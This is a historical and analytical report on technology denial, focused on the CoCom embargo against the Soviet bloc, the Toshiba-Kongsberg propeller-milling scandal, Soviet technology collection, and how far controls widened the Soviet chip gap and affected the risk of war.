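# Technology denial in history: when withholding technology from rivals reduced danger and when it increased it

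## What technology denial is and how to judge whether it made the world safer

Technology denial means withholding goods, knowledge or assistance so that another state gets a capability later, at higher cost or never. The practice is old. *Export Controls and National Security Strategy in the 21st Century* (Ford 2020), a speech by a US assistant secretary of state, mentions that Chinese rulers restricted the export of crossbow triggers and that the Byzantine Empire guarded the recipe for Greek fire. Modern states have mostly used denial regimes. A denial regime is a standing arrangement, usually among several supplier states, for deciding what to withhold and from whom. The best known was CoCom, the Western embargo body that restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc until 1994. A supplier can also act alone, as the Soviet Union did when it cut off its nuclear aid to China. The most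 prominent current case is the American effort to keep advanced computer chips and the machines that make them out of China.

Governments usually justify denial on grounds of safety. They claim that the rival will get the technology later or in a worse form, and that this will reduce strategic danger, meaning the risk of war, the use of weapons of mass destruction or another catastrophe arising from rivalry between states. Most of the evidence concerns the first claim. The second does not necessarily follow from it, because the rival also reacts to losing access.

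### Denial, sanctions and sabotage

Technology denial aims to limit a state's capability and, unlike sanctions, can work without changing its conduct. The legal scholar Andreas Lowenfeld, whose definition *Sanctions and the Blurred Boundaries* adopts, describes sanctions as economic measures by which states express disapproval of another state's acts or induce it to change a policy, a practice or even its form of government. Kilcrease (2026), in *Hit It with Your Best Shot*, a study of twenty American campaigns of economic pressure, notes that technology denial narrows an adversary's military options well before any crisis and is generally not meant to coerce. Førland (1991), in *'Economic Warfare' and 'Strategic Goods'*, objected to calling CoCom a case of sanctions because its members never intended to make Soviet leaders behave differently. Ford calls measures that target behaviour "pressures"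 and those that target capability "impediments".

A sanction has failed at its main purpose if the offending policy stays in place, however much pain it caused, but a denial measure can succeed even if the target government concedes nothing.

Sabotage goes further than either, because it damages things that the target already has. Broadberry and Harrison (2025), in *Do Economic Warfare and Sanctions Work?*, a survey of three centuries of cases, draw the line at violence: sanctions are legal embargoes in peacetime, while economic warfare is armed attack on an economy, from blockade to bombing and sabotage. (Førland uses "economic warfare" for peaceful embargoes too, so the term needs watching from author to author.)

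In practice, states mix all of these. President Reagan's January 1983 directive on the Soviet Union appears in both of Ford's categories. One part aimed to keep up economic pressure for change in the Soviet system, and another to stop transfers of technology that would add substantially to Soviet military power. Against Iran, the United States and others combined supply denial with sanctions meant to bring about a nuclear deal, and later with force. Kilcrease leaves open whether force in such cases completes the economic pressure or shows that it failed. Broadberry and Harrison point out that a measure one side adopts as a step short of war may look like an act of war to the other.

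### How a control works

Most of the technology in dispute is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies* (Gallagher, Rand and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of imagery satellites, which serve civilian and commercial customers, help states verify arms control agreements and get early warning of an attack, and make weapons more accurate. A supplier cannot sell them for civilian use without also giving the buyer a way to make its weapons more accurate.

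Officials put restricted items on a control list. The American list for dual-use goods has ten broad categories, numbered from 0 for nuclear items to 9 for propulsion systems and space vehicles, according to the University of South Alabama's *Examples of dual-use items*. Exporters need an export licence, which is government permission to sell a controlled item to a named foreign buyer, for many sales of listed items. For example, an American company with a foreign order for a listed laser would apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security in the Commerce Department. The bureau has the main responsibility for reviewing applications and issuing licences for dual-use technology, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, and it can attach conditions to a licence.

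Lists and licences are most effective at a chokepoint, a step in a supply chain that few firms or countries can perform. In *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*, Goswami gives the example of advanced chip fabrication, which takes place in a handful of facilities worldwide. Chokepoints depend on physical things, and Gallagher and colleagues expect attempts to deny access to a technology to fail when it consists almost entirely of software.

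A target that obtains a technology must still absorb it, which means being able to use, reproduce and improve it. Xerox sold 4,000 photocopiers to the Soviet Union, but Merton, in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, cites a 1975 survey that found many of them idle years later, while 85 percent of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand on tracing paper. An embargo prevents little when absorption is that poor, whereas a target that absorbs technology well can undo years of enforcement with a few smuggled machines.

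### Five outcomes that debates run together

People who disagree about whether denial "works" are often talking about different results.

The simplest measure is delay, the extra time the target needs because of denial. Reinsch (2020), a trade specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, thinks any policy meant to keep everything from an adversary is bound to fail. He thinks a realistic policy would aim to make the adversary take ten years instead of five, get only part of what it needs and pay ten times what it budgeted.

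The cost that denial imposes on a rival is easier to miss than the delay. Broadberry and Harrison draw here on the economist Mancur Olson, who studied the 1943 Allied air raids on the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt. The raids destroyed half of Germany's ball-bearing industry with no visible effect on war production, because Germany had ample stocks and could cut many inessential uses. But substitutes are expensive and stocks run down, so each further round of adaptation costs more than the last. An embargo on machine tools, for instance, also imposes a cost, because engineers who are copying a foreign tool are not designing something else. Whether this makes anyone safer depends on who bears the cost. If the rival's government protects its weapons programs and squeezes consumers instead, the country remains just as dangerous even though it is poorer.

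Denial may also lead a country to start its own program to make what it was denied, which later denial can no longer stop. Gallagher and colleagues conclude that, after the Cold War, denial slowed determined states but rarely stopped them from acquiring the technology, and that it also spurred domestic development. An embargo can therefore delay a country by years and also lead it to become a producer, so the embargo's advocates and critics can both be right about the same case.

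Loss of supplier leverage overlaps with this but is a separate result. A supplier has leverage as long as a cut-off would hurt the customer. Goswami argues that once the target has a working substitute, its dependence falls irreversibly. The substitute can be domestic or come from a third country. Even friendly customers may "design out" a supplier, removing its parts from a product so that the supplier's export rules no longer apply.

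Official assessments tend to omit the last outcome, the change in the risk of war. In 1958 the economist Thomas Schelling, in a passage that Merton quotes, defined the purpose of export controls as reducing another country's military strength by enough to justify the costs to the country imposing them, including any loss of its own military strength. That is a sensible test of relative power, but a control could pass it and still make war more likely. The *Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act of 2026*, a bill that two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in April 2026, asks for a public report on every American chip control against China. The report would cover each control's effect on China's military, chip industry and AI capabilities, on American firms' revenue and on American technological leadership, but not its effect on the risk of war.

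A rival can also remain dangerous while its technology lags. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom in the *Texas National Security Review*, notes that the Soviet Union remained a grave threat even though its technology trailed American technology from the 1970s on. The study finds that CoCom clearly failed to keep the Soviet Union from becoming a military peer, but that it is less clear whether it succeeded in keeping a Western lead.

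### Why the effect is hard to measure

Knowing what denial achieved would require comparing what happened under the controls with what would have happened without them, which nobody can observe. The usual methods for dealing with this counterfactual problem work badly for technology denial.

Comparing states that faced denial with states that did not can mislead, because suppliers do not choose their targets at random. They refuse the states that seem hostile or most eager for weapons, and those states would have behaved differently anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that suppliers refuse the ten governments keenest on a bomb and three of them build one, while they supply fifty others and one of those builds one. The rates are 30 percent for the refused states and 2 percent for the supplied ones, so refusal looks like a cause of nuclear weapons even if it stopped several of the ten.

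Following a single target over time raises a different problem, because a rival may be slow for its own reasons. Merton reports a 1986 CIA estimate that the Soviet semiconductor industry was eight to nine years behind the American one. The agency judged export controls only "possibly" a factor and put more of the blame on Soviet production and management. Controls could therefore have caused several years of the gap or almost none of it. Writers who cite the size of a gap as proof that controls worked have not shown how much of it the controls caused.

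Timing also makes an embargo's effect hard to isolate. Broadberry and Harrison stress that much else is usually changing during a conflict, and that a state which expects an embargo can stockpile or find other suppliers before it begins. Some of the effect then occurs before the embargo, so comparing the years before and after understates it. They also doubt that datasets of hundreds of sanctions cases solve the problem, because senders and targets differ so much between cases. Technology denial has far fewer major cases, so researchers depend even more on detailed histories of what the target's officials ordered, what arrived, what they built instead, and when.

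The risk of war is harder to measure than any of this. If the risk of a great-power war is 1 percent a year, the chance of forty years without one is about 67 percent. At 2 percent a year, it is still about 45 percent. Four decades of peace, roughly the span of CoCom, are therefore weak evidence of whether a policy halved the danger or doubled it. Judgements have to rest on evidence about mechanisms, such as whether denial delayed a weapon that leaders would have used to threaten others, or whether it persuaded a government that its position would worsen if it waited.

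### A break-even calculation

A simple calculation, made for this report as an illustration, shows how these factors combine. Let r0 be the yearly risk of catastrophe before the rival has the capability and r1 the yearly risk afterwards. Let D be the delay in years, H the number of years we care about, and x the yearly risk added by the hostility that denial causes.

Suppose that without denial the rival gets the capability after T years. As long as the risks are small, one can simply add them up year by year:

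- Without denial, total risk is about T·r0 + (H − T)·r1.
- With denial, total risk is about (T + D)·r0 + (H − T − D)·r1 + H·x.

Subtracting the second line from the first removes T, and denial lowers total risk if

**D(r1 − r0) > Hx.**

If a capability adds 1 percentage point of risk a year, delaying it by four years avoids 4 × 1 = 4 percentage points of risk. Over a thirty-year horizon, the break-even value of x is 4 ÷ 30, or about 0.13 points a year, which is roughly one extra chance in 750 each year. If the hostility adds more than that, denial has made the world more dangerous even though it produced the intended delay.

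The threshold is low because the benefit lasts four years, while the hostility is assumed to last thirty. If the hostility faded after ten years, the threshold would rise to 0.4 points a year. If denial kept the capability away for all thirty years, it would be worthwhile as long as the hostility added less than 1 point a year.

The sign of r1 − r0 also matters, because some capabilities make a rival less dangerous. Satellites, for example, may do so by giving it reliable warning and a way to verify treaties. Denying a rival such capabilities raises the risk even if nobody takes offence.

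The formula omits several factors, some of them larger than the terms it includes. One is the lost chance of an agreement. Gallagher and colleagues observe that the superpowers cooperated to slow the spread of nuclear weapons during their own arms race, and that policymakers have paid little attention to how denial aimed at China and Russia affects the prospects for such cooperation now. Suppose an agreement would cut the yearly risk by half a percentage point for twenty years, a total of 10 points. A denial policy that lowered the chance of reaching it by 40 percentage points would lose 4 points of expected risk reduction, cancelling the policy's entire gain in the example.

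Another omission is how the supplier uses the time. Reinsch's case for delay depends on the United States using the extra years to advance faster itself. That would preserve a lead, but to lower the danger the supplier would have to use the years to reduce r1, for example through better defences, safer command systems or a negotiated limit. Otherwise denial only postpones the same level of risk by four years.

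The formula also spreads x evenly over the horizon, but hostility may not be evenly spread. Broadberry and Harrison describe states that faced economic strangulation and chose to fight immediately with the forces they had, before the losses could weaken them. With a government in that position, almost all the added risk falls in the first year or two, before the supplier has gained much of the delay.

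## How the Western allies ran a shared embargo on the Soviet bloc, and how it leaked

CoCom operated from 1950 to 1994, longer than any other attempt to keep advanced technology from a great power. Its members never signed a treaty and often disagreed about what to withhold. More than a dozen countries had technology that the Soviet Union wanted, so Soviet buyers could look for the one with the loosest controls.

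### A committee without a treaty

In 1948 the US government began asking West European governments to join an embargo on the communist countries. Several doubted that an embargo was legal, and many feared that it would compromise their neutrality. The Berlin crisis, the first Soviet atomic test and the communist victory in China strengthened the American case, and the allies agreed on a framework in November 1949. CoCom began work on 1 January 1950 with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Eight more countries, including West Germany and Japan, had joined by 1953, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Spain and Australia joined in the 1980s, bringing the total to seventeen.

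CoCom's founders probably never wrote their agreement down. Members promised to follow decisions that all of them had approved, but no law obliged them to. They kept the committee's work secret because European governments did not want to be seen discriminating against Soviet trade. West German officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that CoCom would probably collapse if it became a formal organisation.

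In the early years, American aid held the group together. In 1949 US aid to Western Europe was almost $6.3 billion, more than three times the region's $1.8 billion of trade with Eastern Europe. Under the Battle Act, a US law, Washington threatened to end aid to countries that shipped embargoed goods to the communist bloc. It never carried out the threat, and by 1955 Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was worth more than the aid.

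### How the lists and exceptions worked

CoCom kept a munitions list, an atomic energy list and an industrial list. Members rarely argued about the first two. The industrial list covered dual-use items, such as computers and jet engines, in three grades. Members agreed not to sell the most sensitive items without special permission. They could sell items in the second grade in limited quantities, and items in the third in any quantity if they monitored the end use and reported the sale.

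Every few years the members reviewed the lists. Governments submitted proposals and counterproposals, then negotiated over a draft until everyone accepted it. They considered how well the Soviet Union could make each item itself and what military use it might have, according to the CIA's *COCOM Book Cable*, a short official description of the committee. Most reviews changed little. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* describes one in which members started with about 120 embargoed items, removed five and added five that the American delegation had proposed. They could not agree on five electronics items.

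A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item could ask for an exception. A French firm with a Polish buyer for an embargoed computer, for example, applied to the French government, which took the request to CoCom's weekly meeting in Paris. Any member could block it. The rules called for a decision within 18 days, with extensions. The United States broke these deadlines most often, because several of its departments had to agree on an answer first.

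Most requests for exceptions succeeded. In 1977 members considered 1,087 and rejected 31, and the United States objected to 30 of those. American exporters also accounted for the most requests that year, 419, mainly because they led the world in computers. The yearly value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. The approval rate may overstate how lax the committee was, because governments often kept contentious sales off its agenda. When Britain first proposed selling Harrier jets to China, for example, it dealt with other governments directly.

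The procedure also depended on exporters' honesty, because CoCom saw only the sales they reported to their own governments. The CIA cable described this as perhaps the system's greatest weakness.

### A harsher embargo on China

During the Korean War the allies created a separate committee, ChinCom, to restrict trade with China and North Korea. Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* describes CoCom as part of a long competition with another superpower and ChinCom as a punitive response to China's part in the war.

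The extra restrictions became known as the "China differential". When the allies shortened their Soviet list in August 1954, they did not relax the China embargo to match. A document in the CIA's archive shows American officials assembling the China embargo from a special China list, the new Soviet list and the longer Soviet list it had just replaced. China therefore could not buy some goods that its Soviet ally could. This left an obvious weakness, because the Soviet Union could pass those goods on to China. West German officials later objected to easier terms for individual East European countries for the same reason.

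The allies ended the China differential in 1957. In the 1980s the United States reversed it, favoring China over the Soviet Union, and by 1983 it had put China in the same export category as its West European allies, though with special limits on sensitive items. Marks, in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, writes that Nixon began the opening to China partly to widen the split between Beijing and Moscow.

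### Why the controls kept spreading

*Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that a narrow embargo tends to widen. Estimates of the number of items on CoCom's list only partly support this. The list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, at the height of the Korean War, then shrank to 118 by July 1958. It had about 150 items through most of the 1970s. But one item can be a single chemical or a whole class of computers, so coverage can widen while the count stays the same. The United States also kept a longer list of its own and pressed its allies to copy it.

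Part of the pressure came from a change in what American officials thought they should protect. In 1976 a Defense Department advisory panel under Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, argued that knowledge of how to design and manufacture a product mattered most. A buyer whose machine tool wears out has to go back to the seller unless it has learned to make its own. The Defense Department used the Bucy report to draw up a list of militarily critical technologies in fifteen broad areas.

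This approach made it harder to draw the line between civilian and military technology. An official can ask whether a particular computer is going to a bank or a missile factory, but the skills needed to build computers serve both. The Bucy report even favoured controls on widely used commercial computers, on the grounds that these computers would make Soviet society better prepared to exploit advanced technology. European governments objected that their laws covered equipment but gave them no power to stop the sale of know-how.

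Later evidence suggested that products mattered just as much. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), which drew on detailed information about Soviet collection, found that most Soviet requests were for hardware alone. Soviet engineers copied the designs or used the machines directly on production lines.

Crises widened the controls further. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in 1979 in trucks from the Kama River plant, which had Western equipment, and American politicians demanded to know why it had been sold. The United States then persuaded its allies to stop granting exceptions that allowed sales of embargoed goods to the Soviet Union, according to a National Academies study. In January 1982 CoCom held its first ministerial-level meeting in 25 years.

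Officials had another reason to add items to the embargo list, which was that buyers could substitute uncontrolled goods for banned ones. Michael Mastanduno, a political scientist who has studied CoCom for decades, explained in the Texas National Security Review's *Cold War Lessons for Export Controls Against China* that a ban on supercomputers led officials to worry about personal computers, since a buyer might link many together. The allies answered that anyone could buy a personal computer in a shop.

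### The pipeline dispute

The allies had already fallen out over a pipeline once, after the United States tried in November 1962 to stop them from selling wide steel pipe for an oil pipeline from the Soviet Union to Eastern Europe. It went through NATO because it knew Britain would block the measure in CoCom. West Germany made its firms cancel signed contracts, but Britain, Italy and Japan kept selling. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that the embargo delayed the pipeline by only a year, and found that it led the Soviet Union to expand its own pipe production. Many Europeans suspected that Washington was really protecting American oil companies from cheap Soviet oil.

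The quarrel of 1981–82 was more serious. West European governments supported a pipeline to bring Siberian gas to their countries. They wanted the gas and the construction orders, and many also believed that trade would improve relations with Moscow. The Reagan administration opposed the pipeline. After the Polish government declared martial law in December 1981, Washington imposed sanctions on Poland and the Soviet Union, then extended them to companies outside the United States.

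American law applied to American technology even after it was sold abroad. A French firm that had bought a controlled component from the United States needed American permission to resell it, just as an American firm did. According to Galeev and Sastry, no other CoCom member imposed controls of this kind. In the pipeline case, Washington used them to forbid sales that European governments had approved.

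Those governments told their companies to ignore the American order and fulfil their contracts. Margaret Thatcher, normally Reagan's closest ally, said Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend", and the French foreign minister warned that the policy could mark the beginning of the end of the Atlantic alliance. Reagan lifted the sanctions in November 1982. *Hard Then, Harder Now* concludes that they had almost no effect on the Soviet Union.

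CoCom's members had never agreed to use export controls to punish Soviet conduct, and the United States' record made its demand harder to accept. In July 1978 President Carter refused to let the American firm Sperry-Univac sell a computer to TASS, the Soviet news agency. He changed his mind in April 1979, but by then other suppliers were competing for the order, and a French firm eventually won it.

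### Legal sales and Soviet collection

Some of the technology that worried Western officials reached the Soviet Union with their permission. During détente, the easing of East–West tension in the 1970s, the Nixon administration let the American company Bryant Grinder sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings. These bearings are used in the gyroscopes that keep missiles on course, and the machines probably helped the Soviet Union improve its guidance systems. The Office of Technology Assessment mentions a French sale of semiconductor technology to Poland that American rules would have barred and that probably helped Soviet chipmakers too.

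The Soviet government also ran a large collection program, which the West came to understand mainly through Vladimir Vetrov, an officer in Directorate T, the KGB branch responsible for acquiring science and technology. Vetrov had a friend at the French electronics firm Thomson-CSF, Jacques Prévost, who also worked with French counterintelligence (Oleson 2024). Vetrov passed the French a large set of KGB documents, and they gave him the code name Farewell. The documents reached Washington in the early 1980s. They were incomplete, since military intelligence, the GRU, collected separately, and they contained little about equipment for strategic nuclear submarines.

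The 1985 Pentagon paper describes how the Soviet Union collected Western technology. Weapons designers in twelve industries sent requests to the Military Industrial Commission, which coordinated Soviet weapons development. The commission turned the requests into a shopping list, set a budget for each item and assigned it to one or more collectors. One item was an American machine for testing memory chips, which collectors obtained and Soviet engineers copied. Each year the ministries reported what they had received and how many rubles it had saved them.

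The Congressional Research Service (1982) reported that the collectors of Western technology included the KGB, the GRU, the trade ministry, scientific bodies and the East European intelligence services, which Moscow paid partly in weapons. Together they obtained 6,000 to 10,000 pieces of hardware and about 100,000 documents a year. Roughly 90 percent of the documents were unclassified. Among the most valuable were papers on the American F-18 fighter's radar, which the Soviets estimated saved them about five years of development.

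Estimates of how much Western technology the Soviets obtained through spying vary because they measure different things. John McMahon, the CIA's deputy director, said in 1982 that intelligence operations had produced about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. His figure included information intelligence officers gathered openly. The Office of the Secretary of Defense credited Soviet and East European intelligence services with 60 to 70 percent of all fulfilled requests in the late 1970s, and with about 90 percent of those the Soviet government rated most significant.

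These numbers don't measure the share of Western secrets that escaped, the share of Soviet technology that came from the West, or how badly CoCom performed. The theft of a radar manual, for example, is a failure of counterintelligence that export licensing could not have prevented. CoCom's job was closer to stopping what the Pentagon paper calls the trade diversion program, in which the Soviet trade ministry and intelligence services used front companies and false paperwork to buy production equipment in bulk. Through this program and similar channels, the Soviet Union acquired more than 2,500 pieces of equipment for making microelectronics between the early 1970s and early 1980s.

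The same paper reports that collectors fulfilled only about a third of the commission's requests each year, and takes this as a sign that Western security measures and export controls had an effect. Some requests may have been too ambitious, though, and the list of requests was growing by about 15 percent a year.

### The Toshiba-Kongsberg affair

The best-known breach of CoCom's rules involved machines for cutting ship propellers. A submarine's propeller makes noise when water flows unevenly over its blades or forms bubbles that collapse. Smoother and more precisely shaped blades are quieter. To cut the blades' complicated curves, a milling machine has to move its tool or the metal in several directions, called axes, at once. CoCom barred sales to the Soviet bloc of machines with three or more independent axes.

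In 1980 Tekmashimport, a Soviet trading organisation with KGB connections, tried to buy such machines in Japan. It approached a small trading firm, Wako Koeki, which contacted Toshiba Machine, in which the electronics giant Toshiba owned just over half the shares. Toshiba Machine had refused Soviet requests before. *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that it reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling the Soviets similar equipment.

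In April 1981 Toshiba Machine agreed to supply the Soviet Union with four nine-axis machines for $17.4 million. Each was two storeys high and could shape a propeller 30 feet across. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik, a Norwegian state-owned manufacturer, supplied the computers that controlled them. A second contract in April 1983 added four five-axis machines for $10.7 million. These details come from King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014).

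Both companies lied on their applications for export licences. Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that the large machines were a simpler model with two axes, for a civilian plant in Leningrad. Kongsberg told Norwegian officials that its computers would run that simpler model. The companies then sent the equipment directly to the Soviet Union, rather than through a third country as smugglers usually did, and installed it at a Leningrad shipyard.

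There are two accounts of how the West found out. In one, a Wako Koeki employee tried to blackmail his colleagues and Toshiba Machine, then wrote to CoCom. In the other, the US Defense Department noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and traced the cause. Both may be true. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*, Toshiba Machine employees filed more false reports when the Japanese government started asking questions. An American law firm that Toshiba hired to investigate found that Toshiba Machine's top executives had authorised the sales. The firm's report also described burned records and stifled whistle-blowers, according to Time's *Beware Of Machines in Disguise*.

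The scandal became public in 1987. Toshiba Machine's president and two senior executives of the parent company resigned, and police arrested several employees. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, and Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company. Members of Congress smashed Toshiba radios with hammers. The Senate wanted to ban all Toshiba imports for up to five years, but the law Congress passed in 1988 banned imports only from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg, for three years. It also stopped the US government from buying from the Toshiba parent company for the same period.

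Other diversions drew a much weaker response. Galeev and Sastry think American anxiety about Japanese competition explains part of the difference. The affair slowed a campaign in Washington to loosen export controls, as the Multinational Monitor (1987) reported. It also led to far stricter enforcement in Japan.

### Did the machines make Soviet submarines quiet?

According to many accounts of the affair, the machines suddenly made Soviet submarines quieter, by one allegation twenty times quieter. Estimates of what the sale cost the US Navy range from $1 billion to $100 billion, which suggests that nobody could calculate it with any confidence.

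Timing is the best evidence for the claim. A US government source told the Los Angeles Times that French machines were already in the Soviet Union, but that the submarines became silent only after the Toshiba machines arrived. The U.S. Naval Institute (1989) cites official Navy statements that the noise levels of the new Akula class were about ten years ahead of what the Navy had expected.

The dates fit badly with the larger claim that the Toshiba machines started the quieting of Soviet submarines. Two of the large machines were in place by December 1983, and the five-axis machines were working by late 1984. A submarine takes years to design and build, so Soviet engineers must have settled much of the Akula's design before any Toshiba machine was in use. Soviet collectors were also acquiring instruments for submarine quieting in the late 1970s, according to the Office of the Secretary of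 Defense. Engineers use such instruments to identify which parts of a vessel make which sounds. Much of a submarine's noise comes from pumps, gears and turbines inside the hull, and a better propeller does not reduce that noise.

At least one class of Soviet submarine seems to have become quieter before the Toshiba Machine sale. National Security Journal's *Russia’s Victor III-Class Submarine Has a Message for the U.S. Navy* describes the Victor III as alarmingly quiet in the late 1970s and credits secrets from John Walker, an American sailor who spied for Moscow. This popular article is weak evidence on its own, but the CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case* confirms that Walker's ring enabled the Soviet Union to read secure US Navy messages from 1967 to 1984. Those messages could have shown Soviet commanders how easily the Americans were tracking their submarines, and so why it was worth paying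 to make them quieter. Cote's *The Third Battle*, a history of anti-submarine warfare, dates the period of "acoustic parity" from 1980, before Toshiba Machine signed its first contract.

The machines therefore probably improved a quieting effort that was well under way. They may have given the shipyard better propellers, or more of them, several years early. Recordings of the same submarine before and after it received a new propeller would show how much difference the machines made, but navies keep such recordings secret. If Japan and Norway had caught the false paperwork in 1981, Soviet submarines would probably still have become quieter, though perhaps more slowly.

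### From CoCom to Wassenaar

CoCom lost its purpose when the Soviet bloc collapsed, and its members abolished it on 31 March 1994. In July 1996 they and other countries set up the Wassenaar Arrangement, which initially had 33 members, including Russia. *Hard Then, Harder Now* puts the current membership at 42, and China is not a member.

Wassenaar also has a common list of weapons and dual-use goods, but unlike CoCom, it does not name target countries or let any member veto another's sale. Each government decides for itself whether to approve an export, and members exchange information about their sales. This suited the 1990s, when most members worried about states such as Iran and North Korea rather than a rival great power.

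The Wassenaar Arrangement is poorly suited to a renewed great-power rivalry. As relations with the West worsened, Russia obstructed updates to the control lists and used the shared information for intelligence. The lists include the most advanced machines for printing computer chips, but no member has to withhold them from China or anyone else. The United States has therefore sought separate agreements with the few countries that make such equipment.

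## How far the embargo held back Soviet technology, and whether that reduced danger

American officials in the 1980s agreed that the Soviet Union trailed the West in computers and microelectronics, but their estimates of the gap ranged from three to fifteen years. They found it even harder to estimate how much of the gap the embargo had caused. Even if the embargo did hold back Soviet computing, that would not necessarily have made the Soviet Union less dangerous.

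### Estimates of the gap

Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export control effort, published an early estimate in 1978. *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that he thought controls on electronics had contributed to the American lead. A 1983 National Intelligence Estimate, in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, covered military technology in general. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) had the clearest method, comparing the dates when American and Soviet factories first delivered civilian products that did the same job. Six months later, the Office of the Secretary of Defense gave figures for microelectronics in its paper on Soviet collection, but did not show how it reached them.

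In a 1986 paper, the CIA estimated how far the Soviet Union lagged in chips and how far it might have lagged without Western help. The CIA economist James Noren describes the paper in *Watching the Bear*, the agency's history of its work on the Soviet Union. A National Academy of Sciences panel gave its own estimate in 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*.

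| Estimate | Field | American or Western lead |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain, 1978 | Electronics | 2–5 years |
| National Intelligence Estimate, 1983 | Military technology | About 5 years; up to 15 in parts of computing |
| CIA, March 1985 | Memory chips | 3–5 years |
| | Microprocessors | 4–6 years |
| | High-performance magnetic storage | More than 10 years |
| Office of the Secretary of Defense, September 1985 | Microelectronics | 10–12 years in the mid-1970s; 4–6 in 1985 |
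| CIA, 1986 | Advanced integrated circuits | 8–9 years; perhaps 18–19 without Western help |
| National Academy of Sciences panel, 1987 | Technology in general | 5–10 years |

These figures conflict. Mountain's estimate of the lead in 1978 is less than half the Defense Department's later estimate for the mid-1970s, and the 1985 and 1986 figures for chips differ by about four years. They conflict partly because a lead can mean several things. A Soviet institute might produce a working copy of an American chip after four years, while a Soviet factory might need several more to make it reliably in bulk. The CIA's 1985 method considered only the date of first delivery, and its analysts thought that counting volume and quality would add at least several years. Companies outside the communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the analysts suspected that Soviet output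 was between a hundredth and a thousandth of that.

The people making these estimates also had a stake in the results. Mountain was judging his own program, and the Pentagon published its 1985 paper to persuade the West to guard its technology better. The intelligence agencies were unsure too. A follow-up to the 1983 Estimate, the CIA's *Prospects for Soviet Military Technology and Research and Development*, mentions that analysts were re-examining what technology transfer had contributed.

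### How much of the gap the embargo caused

None of these figures isolates the effect of the controls. The 1986 estimate comes closest because it includes a counterfactual, a Soviet Union with no Western help at all. But the difference of about ten years measures how much Soviet chipmakers gained from the technology they obtained, much of it illegally, rather than how much the embargo held them back by denying them the rest. If the technology they obtained saved them ten years, the machines that licensing officials stopped would probably have helped them too.

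In a 1981 book on Soviet trade and technology, the British economist Philip Hanson concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities, because it helped to delay Soviet progress. The evidence at the time did not support a firmer conclusion. Merton quotes a 1979 finding by the Office of Technology Assessment that most observers thought Western technology had helped the Soviet military but could not agree on how much.

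The CIA was more sceptical. Noren calls it "consistently bearish" about embargoes, because other countries were reluctant to join and the Soviet bloc could adjust. In 1961 its analysts calculated that even an embargo by all of NATO and Japan would deny the bloc only about $4 billion of goods, and that most of the harm would come in the first six months, before the bloc turned to other suppliers. But they were considering sanctions on trade in general, and a country can replace most ordinary goods more easily than a machine that only a few companies make. The CIA's doubts about broad embargoes were therefore consistent with its 1986 finding that Western equipment had transformed Soviet chipmaking.

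Another argument against the controls is that the gap persisted both after the United States relaxed them in 1969 and after it tightened them again ten years later. Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023), who make this argument in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, add that even studies designed to find an effect found no substantial evidence of one. But the comparison over time is weaker than it looks, because CoCom never stopped restricting the most advanced equipment, and American companies were improving their chips so quickly that Soviet factories could have gained a great deal from looser rules and still not caught up.

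Merton thinks the best indirect evidence that the controls mattered is how hard the Soviet government lobbied against them. The lobbying suggests that Soviet officials believed the controls did practical harm, although governments also lobby against measures that are merely humiliating.

Defense Department studies, as reported by the Los Angeles Times, found that the Soviet military would save $500 million to $1 billion a year if it could get the technology that the controls denied it, and that the United States would then have to spend an extra $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion to match the Soviet gains. The ratio is 14.6 to 1 at both ends of the range, so the department seems to have multiplied the Soviet saving by a constant. American defence spending was then nearly $300 billion a year, and the CIA valued the Soviet effort at slightly more than the American one over the period from 1965 to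 1989, so even $1 billion would have been only about a third of 1 percent of Soviet military spending. A cheap component can matter a great deal to a weapon, but these figures do not show that it did.

### Copying and poor absorption

Most analysts blamed the Soviet economy for the larger part of the gap. Their best-known example is the Soviet government's decision in the late 1960s to base a new family of large computers, known as Ryad, on IBM's System/360 rather than on Soviet designs. Copies could run the many programs already written for IBM machines. But IBM had announced the System/360 in 1964, and in 1970, before the first Ryads were ready, it introduced the System/370, which Soviet engineers then had to copy. The Office of the Secretary of Defense reproduces a mid-1970s request to collectors for technical documents on several System/370 models and any news of IBM's next projects.

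In *Chip War*, the historian Chris Miller argues that this strategy condemned the Soviet Union to backwardness. By the time its engineers had reproduced a Western plant, Western companies had moved on to newer technology.

The problem was at its worst at a factory in Yerevan that a Japanese company built to make plated-wire memory. This type of computer memory stores data in a magnetic film on fine wires. The company handed over the plant in December 1976, with enough documentation to build duplicates, and stopped making plated-wire memory the same year. The plant could produce 120 million bits of memory a year, but according to the CIA it produced fewer than 8 million in its first 18 months, less than 5 percent of capacity. The Japanese equipment worked, but the Soviet metals used to make the memory were poor.

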